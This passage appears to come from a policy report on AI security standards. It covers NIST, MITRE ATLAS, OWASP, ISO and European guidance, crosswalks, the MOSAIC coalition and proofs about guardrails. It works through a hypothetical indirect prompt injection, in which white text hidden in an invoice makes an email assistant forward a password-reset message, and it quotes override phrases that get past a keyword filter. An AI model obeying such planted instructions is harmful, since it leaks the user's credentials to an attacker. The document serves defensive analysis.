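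In October the Center, by then renamed, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, jointly with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organisations that train or test highly capable agents to monitor the agents and secure the monitoring, keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity, and strengthen containment before starting again. It also advises them to notify the government and anyone affected.

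The practices take little from AML. They concern "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. This definition excludes actions an agent takes because of a prompt injection. The exclusion is reasonable in theory because a hijacked agent and a misbehaving one need different long-term remedies, but staff rarely know at first which they are facing, and most of the ten practices would help with either.

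In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece of 3 December, Parnes (2026) objected that NIST's "playbook", presumably these practices, leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly justified, since the practices are mainly for the organisation running the agent. One of the ten is to coordinate with affected parties, but they include no instructions for a company that finds somebody else's agent in its network. It also makes no difference to that company whether an attacker had instructed the agent.

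NIST is also working on attacks and malfunctions together in its guidance on incident response. Its slides on the subject proposed two categories, "AI under attack" and "misuse or malfunction". The first includes prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning and membership inference, all taken from the AML literature. More than 400 people discussed both categories at a workshop in May 2026. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), follow-up work should include updating SP 800-61, the agency's general guide to responding to security incidents, which reaches security teams that may never read a taxonomy of attacks.

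On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for comment. It will replace the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which covers all the risks of AI, including unfairness and unreliable answers. The first version lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common security concerns, and leaves the choice of controls to other documents. The draft keeps the first version's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. This framework helps the recruitment company decide whether to use the tool at all, which SP 800-53 doesn't address.

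### Are the existing controls enough?

Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI systems to be largely the same as for any other software. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives the main reason, that an AI system's security depends heavily on the computers and networks it runs on. SAFE-AI also supports their view, since its table shows that 78 of its 100 controls are already in the moderate baseline. An agency that has done its ordinary security work has therefore made a start on most of the list, and its assessors don't need to learn a new system.

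The case for new controls rests on the trained model, whose behaviour nobody programmed directly. Kressel and colleagues make this case, although they use only existing controls. They warn that AI systems often behave unpredictably, and that assessors who rely on criteria for ordinary software may overlook threats specific to AI. NIST's outline, for example, links evasion to four controls: impact analyses, threat modelling, quality metrics and the reuse of information about past threats. All four are about how people build and check a model, so a company could carry out every one of them and still have a model that ranks a doctored CV first.

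An old control can also rely on an assumption that no longer holds. To detect unauthorised commands, the outline suggests examining inputs much as developers check for SQL injection. This is reasonable for a predictive model, where the danger is a command hidden in a data file. If NIST copies the advice into the volume on generative AI, readers could conclude that a filter can reliably separate instructions from data in a prompt. The UK's NCSC has warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection in this way.

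NIST could close most of the gap without new controls by filling in the blanks and specifying the tests. The outline's quality metrics control already calls for an organisation to hold back a model that misses its own targets. A target could be the highest success rate the organisation accepts for a given evasion attack. The exfiltration control has a blank for how often to test, which an overlay could fill with "Before release and after each retraining, train a copy on as many queries as one customer can send in a month, and measure how often the copy and the model agree." An assessor could check the number, and the owner of the recruitment tool would learn that a month of queries is enough to copy the whole model.

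The catalogue probably does need new controls for two subjects. The first is adversarial training, which changes how a model learns. No control in the outline or in SAFE-AI calls for it. The second is keeping untrusted text from deciding which tools an agent uses. Neither the outline nor SAFE-AI has a control that does this, although least privilege limits the damage. SP 800-53 has included differential privacy since 2020, so the catalogue can hold measures that only a data scientist can apply. NIST has asked practitioners to name controls that the catalogue lacks, and a short proposal with a test attached would answer that request better than another list of attacks.

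### When voluntary text becomes binding

NIST has no power to fine anyone, but other bodies can make its documents compulsory. FIPS 200, a mandatory federal standard, requires federal agencies to protect their systems with controls from SP 800-53. The overlays will be optional even for these agencies, since NIST leaves each organisation to apply the controls as needed. An agency with a recruitment model at the moderate level has to apply least privilege, but it may ignore what the overlay adds to the control's discussion. The exfiltration control is not in the moderate baseline, so it becomes an obligation only if the agency writes it into the system's security plan.

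Companies usually encounter the SP 800-53 catalogue through contracts. A cloud provider that wants to sell to federal agencies has to satisfy SP 800-53 baselines under the FedRAMP programme. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, and contractors may eventually have to meet it. A private buyer can require a supplier to follow an overlay by naming it in the purchase agreement.

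Some states reward companies for following NIST's guidance but don't require it. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to SP 800-53 or the Cybersecurity Framework. The defence might help if an attacker extracted applicants' records from the recruitment model, but not if a rival only copied the model. Texas's AI law of 2025 protects companies that find their own violations through an internal review, if they substantially comply with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar framework. The law refers to the profile's most recent version, so NIST can change what a company in Texas has to show in court by revising the profile, without a vote in the state's legislature.

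## Whether the documents agree with one another

A company that sells a recruitment tool in Texas and in Germany may have to show a Texas court that it followed NIST's guidance and show a German authority that it followed a European standard. The company can avoid repeating most of the work only if the two documents recommend the same controls. Two documents may use the same name for an attack, or list the same threats, and still recommend different controls.

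### One malicious email in five documents

Suppose an assistant built on a language model can read and summarise an accountant's email and send replies. An attacker emails her an invoice containing an instruction, in white text, to find the latest password-reset message and forward it to an outside address. When the accountant asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden instruction and forwards the message.

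This is indirect prompt injection, and all five main documents deal with prompt injection in some form. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, ATLAS and the AI Exchange are free to read. ISO/IEC 27090 must be bought, and the free preview of prEN 18282 leaves out the measures, so outsiders cannot check some entries without paying.

| Document | Name | Where it belongs | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 | Generative systems, under availability, integrity and privacy | Assume the model will sometimes produce malicious output; let one model read mail and a different one send it |
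| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, AML.T0051, with an indirect variant | A technique; in a similar case, MITRE assigned it to the "execution" tactic | Give the agent no permissions its user lacks; stop automatic tool use once untrusted text has entered |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Indirect prompt injection | Threats that arrive through the model's input | Separate untrusted text from instructions; limit the model's privileges; have people oversee it |
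| ISO/IEC 27090 | Prompt injection; *not public: whether it treats the indirect form separately* | Clause 6, on types of compromise | *Not public* |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Indirect prompt injection | The definitions, and probably the page on generative AI in clause 10 | *Not public* |

The names agree well, better than those for model extraction, but related terms cover different attacks. The European draft's broad definition of "model evasion" covers the invoice, while NIST's index has no entry for evasion of generative systems. A supplier using NIST's terms could truthfully report that its assistant had suffered no evasion attacks, and a customer using the European draft could call the report false.

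The lists of threats also agree, since each includes the attack. A count of matching entries would not show this agreement, because the documents divide the attack differently. A reader using NIST's list might file the invoice under indirect prompt injection and "compromising connected resources". An ATLAS analyst would record several steps, from the arrival of the email to the loss of the password-reset message. The five lists are not independent, because the volunteers of the OWASP AI Exchange send text to the drafters of the ISO and European standards and plan to bring it further into line with ATLAS and NIST.

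The controls agree least. The three free texts share a general idea, which is that the owner has to limit what a deceived model can do. They differ on how to do it, and for the accountant the differences matter:

- Limiting the assistant to its user's permissions would not help, just as in the Jira attack, because the accountant may forward her own mail.
- Stopping automatic tool use after untrusted text has entered would block the attack. But every incoming email is untrusted, so she would have to approve every action. At 60 actions a day she would probably soon approve them without reading.
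- Splitting the work between two models helps only if the one that reads cannot pass the attacker's instruction to the one that sends. The owner could restrict the first model to fixed fields such as the sender, amount and due date, but the accountant would then lose her summaries.
- Separating untrusted text from instructions is cheap, but the model may follow the hidden line anyway.

Three companies could each carefully follow a different one of these texts and sell quite different assistants. An auditor could not fault any of the companies, because none of the texts sets a requirement.

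The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, reached a similar view of AI frameworks in general. It found that their approaches to risk had much in common but varied in level of detail, and it noted that the literature lacked a comparison of technical controls.

### What a crosswalk records

A crosswalk is a table that links the terms or controls of one document to those of another. To make one, somebody reads each clause in the first document and records the related clauses in the second. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists more than ten for its AI Risk Management Framework, most of them made by organizations outside NIST. INCITS supplied the crosswalks for two ISO/IEC standards on risk and impact assessment, Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001, and public bodies in Japan, Korea and Singapore supplied those for their own countries' guides. None of the crosswalks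 is specifically about attacks.

NIST's staff review each submitted crosswalk before listing it. They check that it reflects the framework accurately, maps to a resource that is free to use, and contains no advertising. The free-access rule cannot be very strict, since ISO charges for the standards in several of the listed crosswalks. The published conditions do not include a check that the crosswalk reflects the other document accurately, and NIST states that a listing implies neither endorsement nor full coverage.

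A link in Microsoft's crosswalk may not show how closely two documents agree. For example, one outcome in NIST's framework is that an organisation has a way to decide how much risk management it needs, based on its risk tolerance. The crosswalk links this to three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, entitled "General", "AI risk assessment" and "AI risk treatment". A company that satisfies those clauses cannot tell from the link whether it has achieved the whole outcome or only part of it.

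Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, describe this as a common fault. Their report for NIST explains that a bare link does not show whether two controls are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other. They ask anyone who makes a crosswalk to record who will use it and why, what kinds of content it links, in which direction, and how complete it is. They also define labels for the links. Some of these are easy to apply to the email assistant:

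| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The two have the same content | "The user approves all outgoing mail" and "No mail leaves without the user's approval" |
| Subset of | The second contains everything in the first, and more | "The user approves mail to outside addresses" and "The user approves all outgoing mail" |
| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has something the other lacks | "The user approves mail to outside addresses" and "The user approves mail with attachments" |
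| Contrary | Part of one contradicts part of the other | "Keep every prompt for investigators" and "Delete the text of emails after processing" |

The "contrary" label matters most here because a crosswalk without labels links contradictory controls in the same way as equal ones. A company could take the link as proof of agreement and then find that it cannot carry out both controls.

Missing links can also mislead readers. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table with every remote connection would be useless. A gap in the table may mean that its author considered a connection too weak to list. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security programmes, gives more detail about its links. It labels many of those between its own requirements and ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, as "subset", so customers can see that the match is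 only partial.

Accurately labeling two controls "equal" doesn't show that either one works. Suppose two guides both recommend a filter that deletes emails containing the phrase "ignore your instructions". An attacker who writes "disregard what you were told" gets past both. Scarfone and colleagues allow authors to compare controls by the results of carrying them out, but two useless controls have the same result. To learn whether the filter protects the accountant, somebody has to send the assistant malicious emails and count how many succeed.

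Crosswalks also need maintenance. NIST's first table for ISO/IEC 23894, from January 2023, used the final draft of that standard, and INCITS replaced the table in August 2025. The framework's successor, which NIST released as a draft in December 2026, will presumably require people to check all the other crosswalks again.

### OpenCRE and links through a common requirement

If people make a crosswalk for each pair of documents, *n* documents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, which is 45 for ten documents. When one of the ten changes, somebody has to revise nine crosswalks.

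OpenCRE (Open Common Requirement Enumeration) is an open-source project that connects standards through a catalogue of common requirements. Contributors link each requirement to the relevant sections of many standards, so they don't have to map every standard to every other. Ten documents need only ten sets of links, and a new edition of one document affects only its own set. An engineer can look up a requirement and go straight to the passages on it in each standard.

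The drawback is that two passages linked to the same requirement may have nothing else in common. Treat a common requirement *H* and two controls *A* and *B* as sets of measures. Then

*A* ∩ *H* ≠ ∅ and *B* ∩ *H* ≠ ∅ do not imply *A* ∩ *B* ≠ ∅

Two controls can both fall under "limit what the assistant can do" without being interchangeable. One might give the assistant its own account with restricted access, while the other requires the accountant to approve mail to outside addresses. A company that has carried out the first has done nothing towards the second. Labelling both as subsets of the broader concept would not help, since two subsets need not overlap. The company could treat them as the same only if both were equal to that concept. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that one control may support a second in a different way from how the second supports a third.

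OpenCRE's data and code are public, so anyone can inspect a link and propose a correction, which is an advantage over a table that one company wrote and nobody has revised. But a useful check requires somebody who knows both texts, and for an ISO standard that person has to buy a copy. Public review also comes too late for a wrong link inside a standard. The note in prEN 18282 that equates data poisoning with ordinary data processing is in effect a one-line crosswalk, and it would remain in the standard until the next edition.

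### MOSAIC

A crosswalk connects finished texts. MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) is an attempt to get authors to agree before their texts are finished. It began on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only forum in Arlington, Virginia. The AI Exchange convened the forum, and the SANS Institute co-hosted it.

SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) names seven founders: OWASP, SANS, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Their first steps were to set up a shared platform on GitHub, agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean, and write rules for how the group works and admits members. The AI Exchange also presented a shared taxonomy, built on OpenCRE, which links terms and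 controls across the participants' documents and was already online in a trial version.

The founders want different amounts of coordination. Rob van der Veer, who led the forum, said the job was to connect the existing frameworks, not to build another. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* records a decision to keep participants "fully independent". But CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists publishing best practices among the aims, and best practices under a joint name would be hard to distinguish from another framework.

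In May, van der Veer (2026) told OWASP's board in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* that the worst case was a map of initiatives in a standard format, with a few of them working on terminology. The best case was a platform with many organisations that spoke with "one voice". He also asked the board to hurry the GitHub project through because he did not want other participants in the group, which was formed to reduce duplication, to start rival projects.

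So far the results are closer to his worst case. In MOSAIC's *Roadmap* from early summer, shared definitions and a common "initiative card" for describing each project are listed as work in progress. The *Roadmap* also lists the identity of AI agents as a first joint topic, with NIST as convenor. A mail server that can tell the email assistant from the accountant can apply stricter rules to the assistant. The group planned to finish a charter by 1 August 2026 and have the organisations approve it, because the founding commitments were personal. In June OWASP's *MOSAIC* repository had no published releases, and the group does not appear to have announced an adopted charter or any agreed definitions since.

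Eight months is a short time for eight initiatives run largely by busy people and volunteers. The membership is a more lasting problem, because MITRE, ISO, CEN and CENELEC are not among MOSAIC's founders. Of the five documents in the table that mention prompt injection, only NIST's taxonomy and the AI Exchange come from founders. MOSAIC's *News & announcements* mentions plans to align with SC 42, ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee, but a different subcommittee, SC 27, wrote ISO/IEC 27090. For now, MOSAIC's connection with that standard and the European one depends mostly on van der Veer, who works on both.

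### Coordination or variety?

MOSAIC's founders argue that conflicting guidance leads to breaches. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute said that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. This is believable, since NIST's index is hard to match to ATLAS. The statistics in the announcement are weaker support for the founders' argument because they are about skills. In a SANS survey, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to deal with current threats, and 27% reported breaches directly linked to such gaps. A team with too few skilled people would struggle even if all the guides agreed, though it would waste less time choosing between them.

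New guidance keeps appearing. In August, less than four months after MOSAIC began, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed guidelines called SAFE, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). MITRE had already published SAFE-AI, which maps attacks to US federal controls, so practitioners now have two documents with almost the same name.

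Some of this variety is justified because readers need different things. A researcher comparing attacks needs NIST's dimensions, such as the attacker's knowledge. An analyst investigating the forwarded password needs the steps in ATLAS. A lawyer who has to show compliance with Article 15 wants the headings of prEN 18282, which follow the law. A single document for all three would be long, and each reader would skip most of it.

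Variety also protects against shared mistakes. Suppose that each of five groups has a one in five chance of overlooking a new attack. If they work independently, the chance that all five overlook it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. If four of them copy the first, it is still one in five. The real documents lie somewhere in between, since their authors read the same research and some of them borrow text. But the calculation flatters variety, because it assumes that somebody reads all five documents. A small company will probably read one, and for that company it matters only whether that one is right.

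The two arguments apply to different things, so the groups can act on both. They can agree on names and identifiers with little downside and no loss of information, since a shared name doesn't make an attack harder to discover. It is better for them to compile lists of threats separately, then compare the lists and investigate every difference. For controls, the most useful thing MOSAIC could publish is a list of contradictions. The accountant's employer can cope with four pieces of advice on prompt injection if somebody explains which of them conflict and which stop the attack.

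### "Super intelligence" and a common vocabulary

The most basic term in these documents now has two forms. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other texts that are not laws. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

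Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations only a week before the order, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on social media, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. ISO would have needed rounds of comment and a vote of its national bodies to make the same change.

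The law has not changed yet, and for the purposes of the order, SI covers whatever federal law already defines as AI. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI and possible changes to the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can enact these. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* advises organisations to prepare for two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in all.

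NIST's draft taxonomy, by Hamin and four co-authors, was published six weeks after the order and refers to "SI systems" in its abstract. NIST's announcement refers to an "Agentic SI Attacks Taxonomy index", which a European engineer looking for attacks on AI agents might not recognise. The damage is limited because the field's own terms, including evasion, data poisoning, prompt injection and adversarial machine learning, do not contain "AI" and have not changed. The draft's keywords still include "artificial intelligence", so a search for the old term should find it.

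The new name is more confusing outside government. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person, but in NIST's draft the term also covers spam filters. A manager who reads that the document is about securing super intelligence may reasonably conclude that it doesn't apply to her company's spam filter.

A glossary can deal with this as long as "SI system" and "AI system" mean the same thing. The US and ISO definitions never matched exactly. The US statute describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, whereas ISO/IEC 22989, which supplies the terms for ISO/IEC 27090, also includes systems that generate content. A program that only writes advertising copy clearly fits the ISO definition, but whether it fits the US one is open to argument. In the labels of Scarfone and colleagues, the relationship between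 the two terms is probably "intersects with" rather than "equal".

Congress could widen the gap by reserving "SI" for the most capable systems. A door opened by face recognition would then be an AI system under ISO's definition but no longer an SI system under US law, and a federal rule on securing SI might not cover it. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), warns of a similar divergence from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. Until there is a new definition, NIST could prevent most misunderstandings by adding a sentence to its glossary explaining that "SI system" corresponds to "AI system" in ISO/IEC 22989, and where the two differ. Anyone can ask NIST to add this sentence while the draft is open for comment.

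## Whether a written standard can keep pace with attackers

Even if all the documents agreed on names, threats and controls, they could all be out of date. A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. New attacks appear faster than committees revise standards.
2. No finite set of defences stops every attack.
3. A standard that lists attacks and defences therefore gives its users false assurance.

The dates support the first statement for some kinds of attack but not others. A NIST scientist has published a proof supporting the second, but it shows less than NIST's announcement suggests. The third follows only if people assume that a system that conforms to a standard is secure.

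### How old the text is when people use it

Prompt injection is the clearest test because it was named on a known date, in September 2022. NIST's taxonomy covered it 16 months later. The European draft's definition became public after 44 months, and ISO/IEC 27090 came out after 49. Attacks on agents have no such starting date, but the Jira attack of June 2025 can serve as a marker. MITRE added a set of agent techniques to ATLAS three months after that attack, and NIST published a draft index of attacks on agents after 17 months.

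The intervals between versions vary even more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, gives the figures for AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001.

| Document | Time between versions |
|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | One month |
| AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents | Three months |
| NIST taxonomy | 14 months between finished editions, then 20 to the next draft |
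| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Almost four years, from 2023 to the draft of its successor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Probably five years |

These intervals don't include the time between the last technical change and publication. If drafters stop changing the content *d* months before publication and issue a new edition every *L* months, the average age of the content while people are using it is

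*d* + *L*/2

For ISO/IEC 27090, the delay between freezing the content and publishing it is about seven months. If ISO replaces the standard after five years, its content will be 37 months old on average over that period and 67 months old on the last day. If a standard were updated every quarter, with its content frozen one month before each release, the content would be two and a half months old on average.

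Practitioners' lists fill some of the gap. By April 2026, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), OWASP had a separate project on the risks of agent "skills", which are add-ons like the poisoned one that 16 ClawdBot users ran. But even a monthly catalogue can lag. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. This is a fair criticism of the incidents in ATLAS, but ATLAS also includes techniques that have worked only in research. Cisco also has its own framework to promote.

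An attack can be missing from a standard for reasons other than slow drafting. The guide *Securing AI Systems* (June 2025) describes attacks that it found missing from the March edition of NIST's taxonomy, including code injection and adversarial fine-tuning. Neither attack was new. NIST deliberately leaves out ordinary software faults such as code injection, and its text already covered fine-tuning attacks but did not index them.

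Whether standards can keep pace also depends on what counts as a new attack. Researchers had described evasion, poisoning, model extraction and membership inference before ISO published its first report on trustworthy AI in 2020. Prompt injection is the only major family to have appeared since, and many attacks on agents are indirect prompt injections against a model that has tools. Variants with new wordings, hiding places or target products appear all the time. A standard that requires protection against instructions in any text the model reads may not need revision for years, whereas a list of twelve phrases for a filter to block will be out of date before the committee votes on it. The sceptic's objection therefore holds for variants but mostly not for families, though ISO's four years show how long users may wait when a new family appears.

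### The NIST proof

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. "Guardrails" here means everything a system's owner uses to enforce a policy on prompts, including filters, training and limits on tools. Apostol Vassilev first set out the proof in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026).

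In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any finite, consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of this result, which concerns the length of computer programs.

He begins with an ideal system that accepts text of any length, has unlimited computing power and does everything by computation. The owner has a policy Π that blocks a set of prompts. A checker *C* receives a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, and answers 1 only if *p* really proves *T*. According to the theorem, every checker has a blind spot. There is always a true statement *T* about the blocked prompts for which

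*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*

The argument runs as follows:

1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts *x*, it is therefore true that no program of *n* bits or fewer prints *x*. This is the statement *T*.
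3. Now write a program that searches through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. When the checker accepts a proof of *T* for some *x*, the program prints that *x* and stops.
4. The program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long.
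5. If the program ever stopped, 10,020 bits would have been enough to print a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the program never stops. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of *T* for any *x*, even though *T* is true for infinitely many of them.

#### From the theorem to real guardrails

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and *x* is a prompt that the policy already blocks. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the preprint contains no argument for this step. Taken literally, the conclusion is false, because a chatbot that refuses every message follows a finite rule and no prompt gets past it. Such a chatbot is useless, so a complete argument would have to assume that the system answers legitimate requests.

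Real models also limit the length of a prompt, which makes the number of possible prompts finite. Vassilev offers a second, weaker version of the theorem for this case. The fixed part of the search program has to contain the checker, so the contradiction arises only if the checker is short enough. The theorem therefore does not rule out a checker that contains a complete table of answers. The owner of a help page with 50 fixed questions could build such a table and test every entry. This is infeasible for free text, because there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of exactly 100 characters even if people use only 26 letters and a space. The obstacle for real systems is therefore practical rather than logical. Vassilev points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt.

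A second theorem comes closer to supporting the sceptic. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper must admit the safe programs, which never perform a forbidden operation, and refuse the rest. One program might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden operation if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, states that no such number exists, so certifying this program as safe would prove the conjecture.

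Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook can admit every safe program and no unsafe one if a machine has to be able to check the evidence for each approval in finite time. A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem, because every rulebook of *n* bits that admits no unsafe program also leaves out some safe program of about *n* bits. But a rulebook doesn't need to classify every program. It can use a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. For example, a company could let its agent run only programs built from a few approved templates, even though this would exclude some harmless ones. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases come from adversaries and are not typical. That is not very reassuring in security, where adversaries choose the cases. However, his theorem is about programs, so it supports the sceptic's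 claim about prompts only by analogy.

Neither result makes defences useless. Vassilev's proof doesn't show how to find a prompt that works or estimate how long the search would take, and it doesn't cover poisoned training data or stolen model files. The owner can also still limit what a model can do if such a prompt gets through.

Experiments support the sceptic better than either theorem does. They show that published defences that withstand fixed attacks usually fail once attackers adapt to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found this for 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes the same result in other recent tests. A standard that recommends a defence by name therefore risks recommending one that no longer works.

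### Measuring the gaps

Whether a standard gives false assurance depends on what its users believe. ISO/IEC 27090 offers no certificate and the draft European standard offers no guarantee, so neither should falsely assure a careful reader. But *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that many companies use general AI frameworks as if they were security guides. It is the most detailed attempt to measure what these companies miss.

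For that study, five researchers read three documents line by line between May 2023 and May 2024. The documents were NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. The researchers looked for advice that could weaken security if a company followed it exactly as written. They recorded 136 concerns, including undefined phrases such as "acceptable limits", and rated each for probability and severity. The researchers agreed closely, with scores between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns.

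The headline result is that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks "unaddressed", compared with 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit. But the formula behind these percentages measures something else:

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high / all concerns

A document with 50 serious faults and 50 trivial ones would have a gap of 50%, so it would look twice as good as a document whose only fault is serious, which would have a gap of 100%.

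The figures also conflict. One table lists 78 concerns for ALTAI and 28 for NIST, but the detailed sections reverse them. NIST's gap is 69.23% in one place and 56.41% in another, while the counts in the detailed sections give 63% (49 of 78). Those counts also give 61% for ALTAI (17 of 28) and 63% for the ICO (19 of 30), so the ranking of the three documents isn't meaningful. The study also acknowledges that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards.

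Its finding that experienced readers keep finding vague advice is more reliable, but the vagueness has little to do with how fast AI changes. An earlier audit using the same basic method found 148 issues in three ordinary digital compliance standards.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compared 16 frameworks with a list of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. The highest score was 65.3%, for the framework from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. Five threats appeared in none of the frameworks. The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, which means that the same agents may act differently each time, so a passed test is less informative.

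The three-point scale behind these scores seems to run from 1 to 3. If so, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%, and 65.3% would be just under half of the available range. A generative AI model produced about 1,700 candidates for the list of threats, and a single certified professional did the first review. Nguyen and colleagues also told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single systems, so that the list would not repeat NIST's publications. Older documents about single systems were therefore likely to score badly. The study gives drafters a useful list of subjects to consider, but its percentages don't measure how much protection a company would get.

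A company that uses a slowly updated framework together with a frequently updated catalogue will miss fewer threats than one that uses the framework alone. *From Models to Services* (2026) examined what several documents cover for businesses that sell access to a model. NIST's profile for generative AI does not list the risk of resource abuse, such as an attacker running up the owner's computing bill. OWASP's list for language model applications includes it as "unbounded consumption", and ATLAS has a technique called "cost harvesting", although catalogue entries like these only identify a threat.

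### Does following a standard reduce incidents?

None of these studies counts incidents, and no published study appears to show that following an AI security standard reduces them. Nobody could have measured this yet for ISO/IEC 27090, which has been on sale for less than two months.

The nearest evidence comes from conventional security. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared organisations' incidents in the six months before and after they changed their controls. There were fewer incidents afterwards, and staff dealt with them faster. This is encouraging, but organisations often tighten security after a bad period, so the number of incidents might have fallen anyway.

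Security standards for payment cards have a longer record. In *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, Park and Hastings (2025) cite earlier work showing that the card industry's security standard can reduce fraud, but report that only 32.4% of organisations fully complied with it in 2022. Even frequent revisions to a good standard do little for a company that ignores most of it.

Trout and colleagues draw on the history of electrical safety. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894, introduced a standard in 1996 for a device that detects dangerous electrical arcs. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other changes in buildings and appliances may explain part of the decline. Apart from the difference in speed, the comparison with AI is imperfect because attackers, unlike electrical faults, look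 for ways around safeguards.

Insurers could eventually provide better evidence. Trout and colleagues want them to pool data on AI incidents, as malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists did with claims from the 1970s on. Researchers could then compare similar companies that do and don't follow a standard. They would have to account for differences in monitoring, because companies that follow the standard might appear to have more incidents only because they detect more of them.

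### Writing standards that can change

Trout and colleagues write that drafters of standards must either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or use abstract phrases such as "state of the art", which give users and auditors little guidance. There are several ways to ease this dilemma, but each has a drawback.

#### Requiring a process

Over 30 years, software security progressed from attacking finished programs, through analysing their code and design, to standards based on a company's processes, according to a report quoted in *On AI Security*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog. A process requirement such as "test against current prompt injection attacks before each release" remains valid when the attacks change.

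The drawback is that two companies can follow the same process and mean different things by a pass. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that neither NIST's risk framework nor ISO/IEC 23894 defines a successful attack. Suppose that in 40 of 100 tests, the accountant's email assistant drafts the message the attacker wants, but she refuses every time to send it. One tester could report a success rate of 40% and another 0%. A good European requirement would make providers set a limit on the success rate in advance, but a company also has to define what counts as a success.

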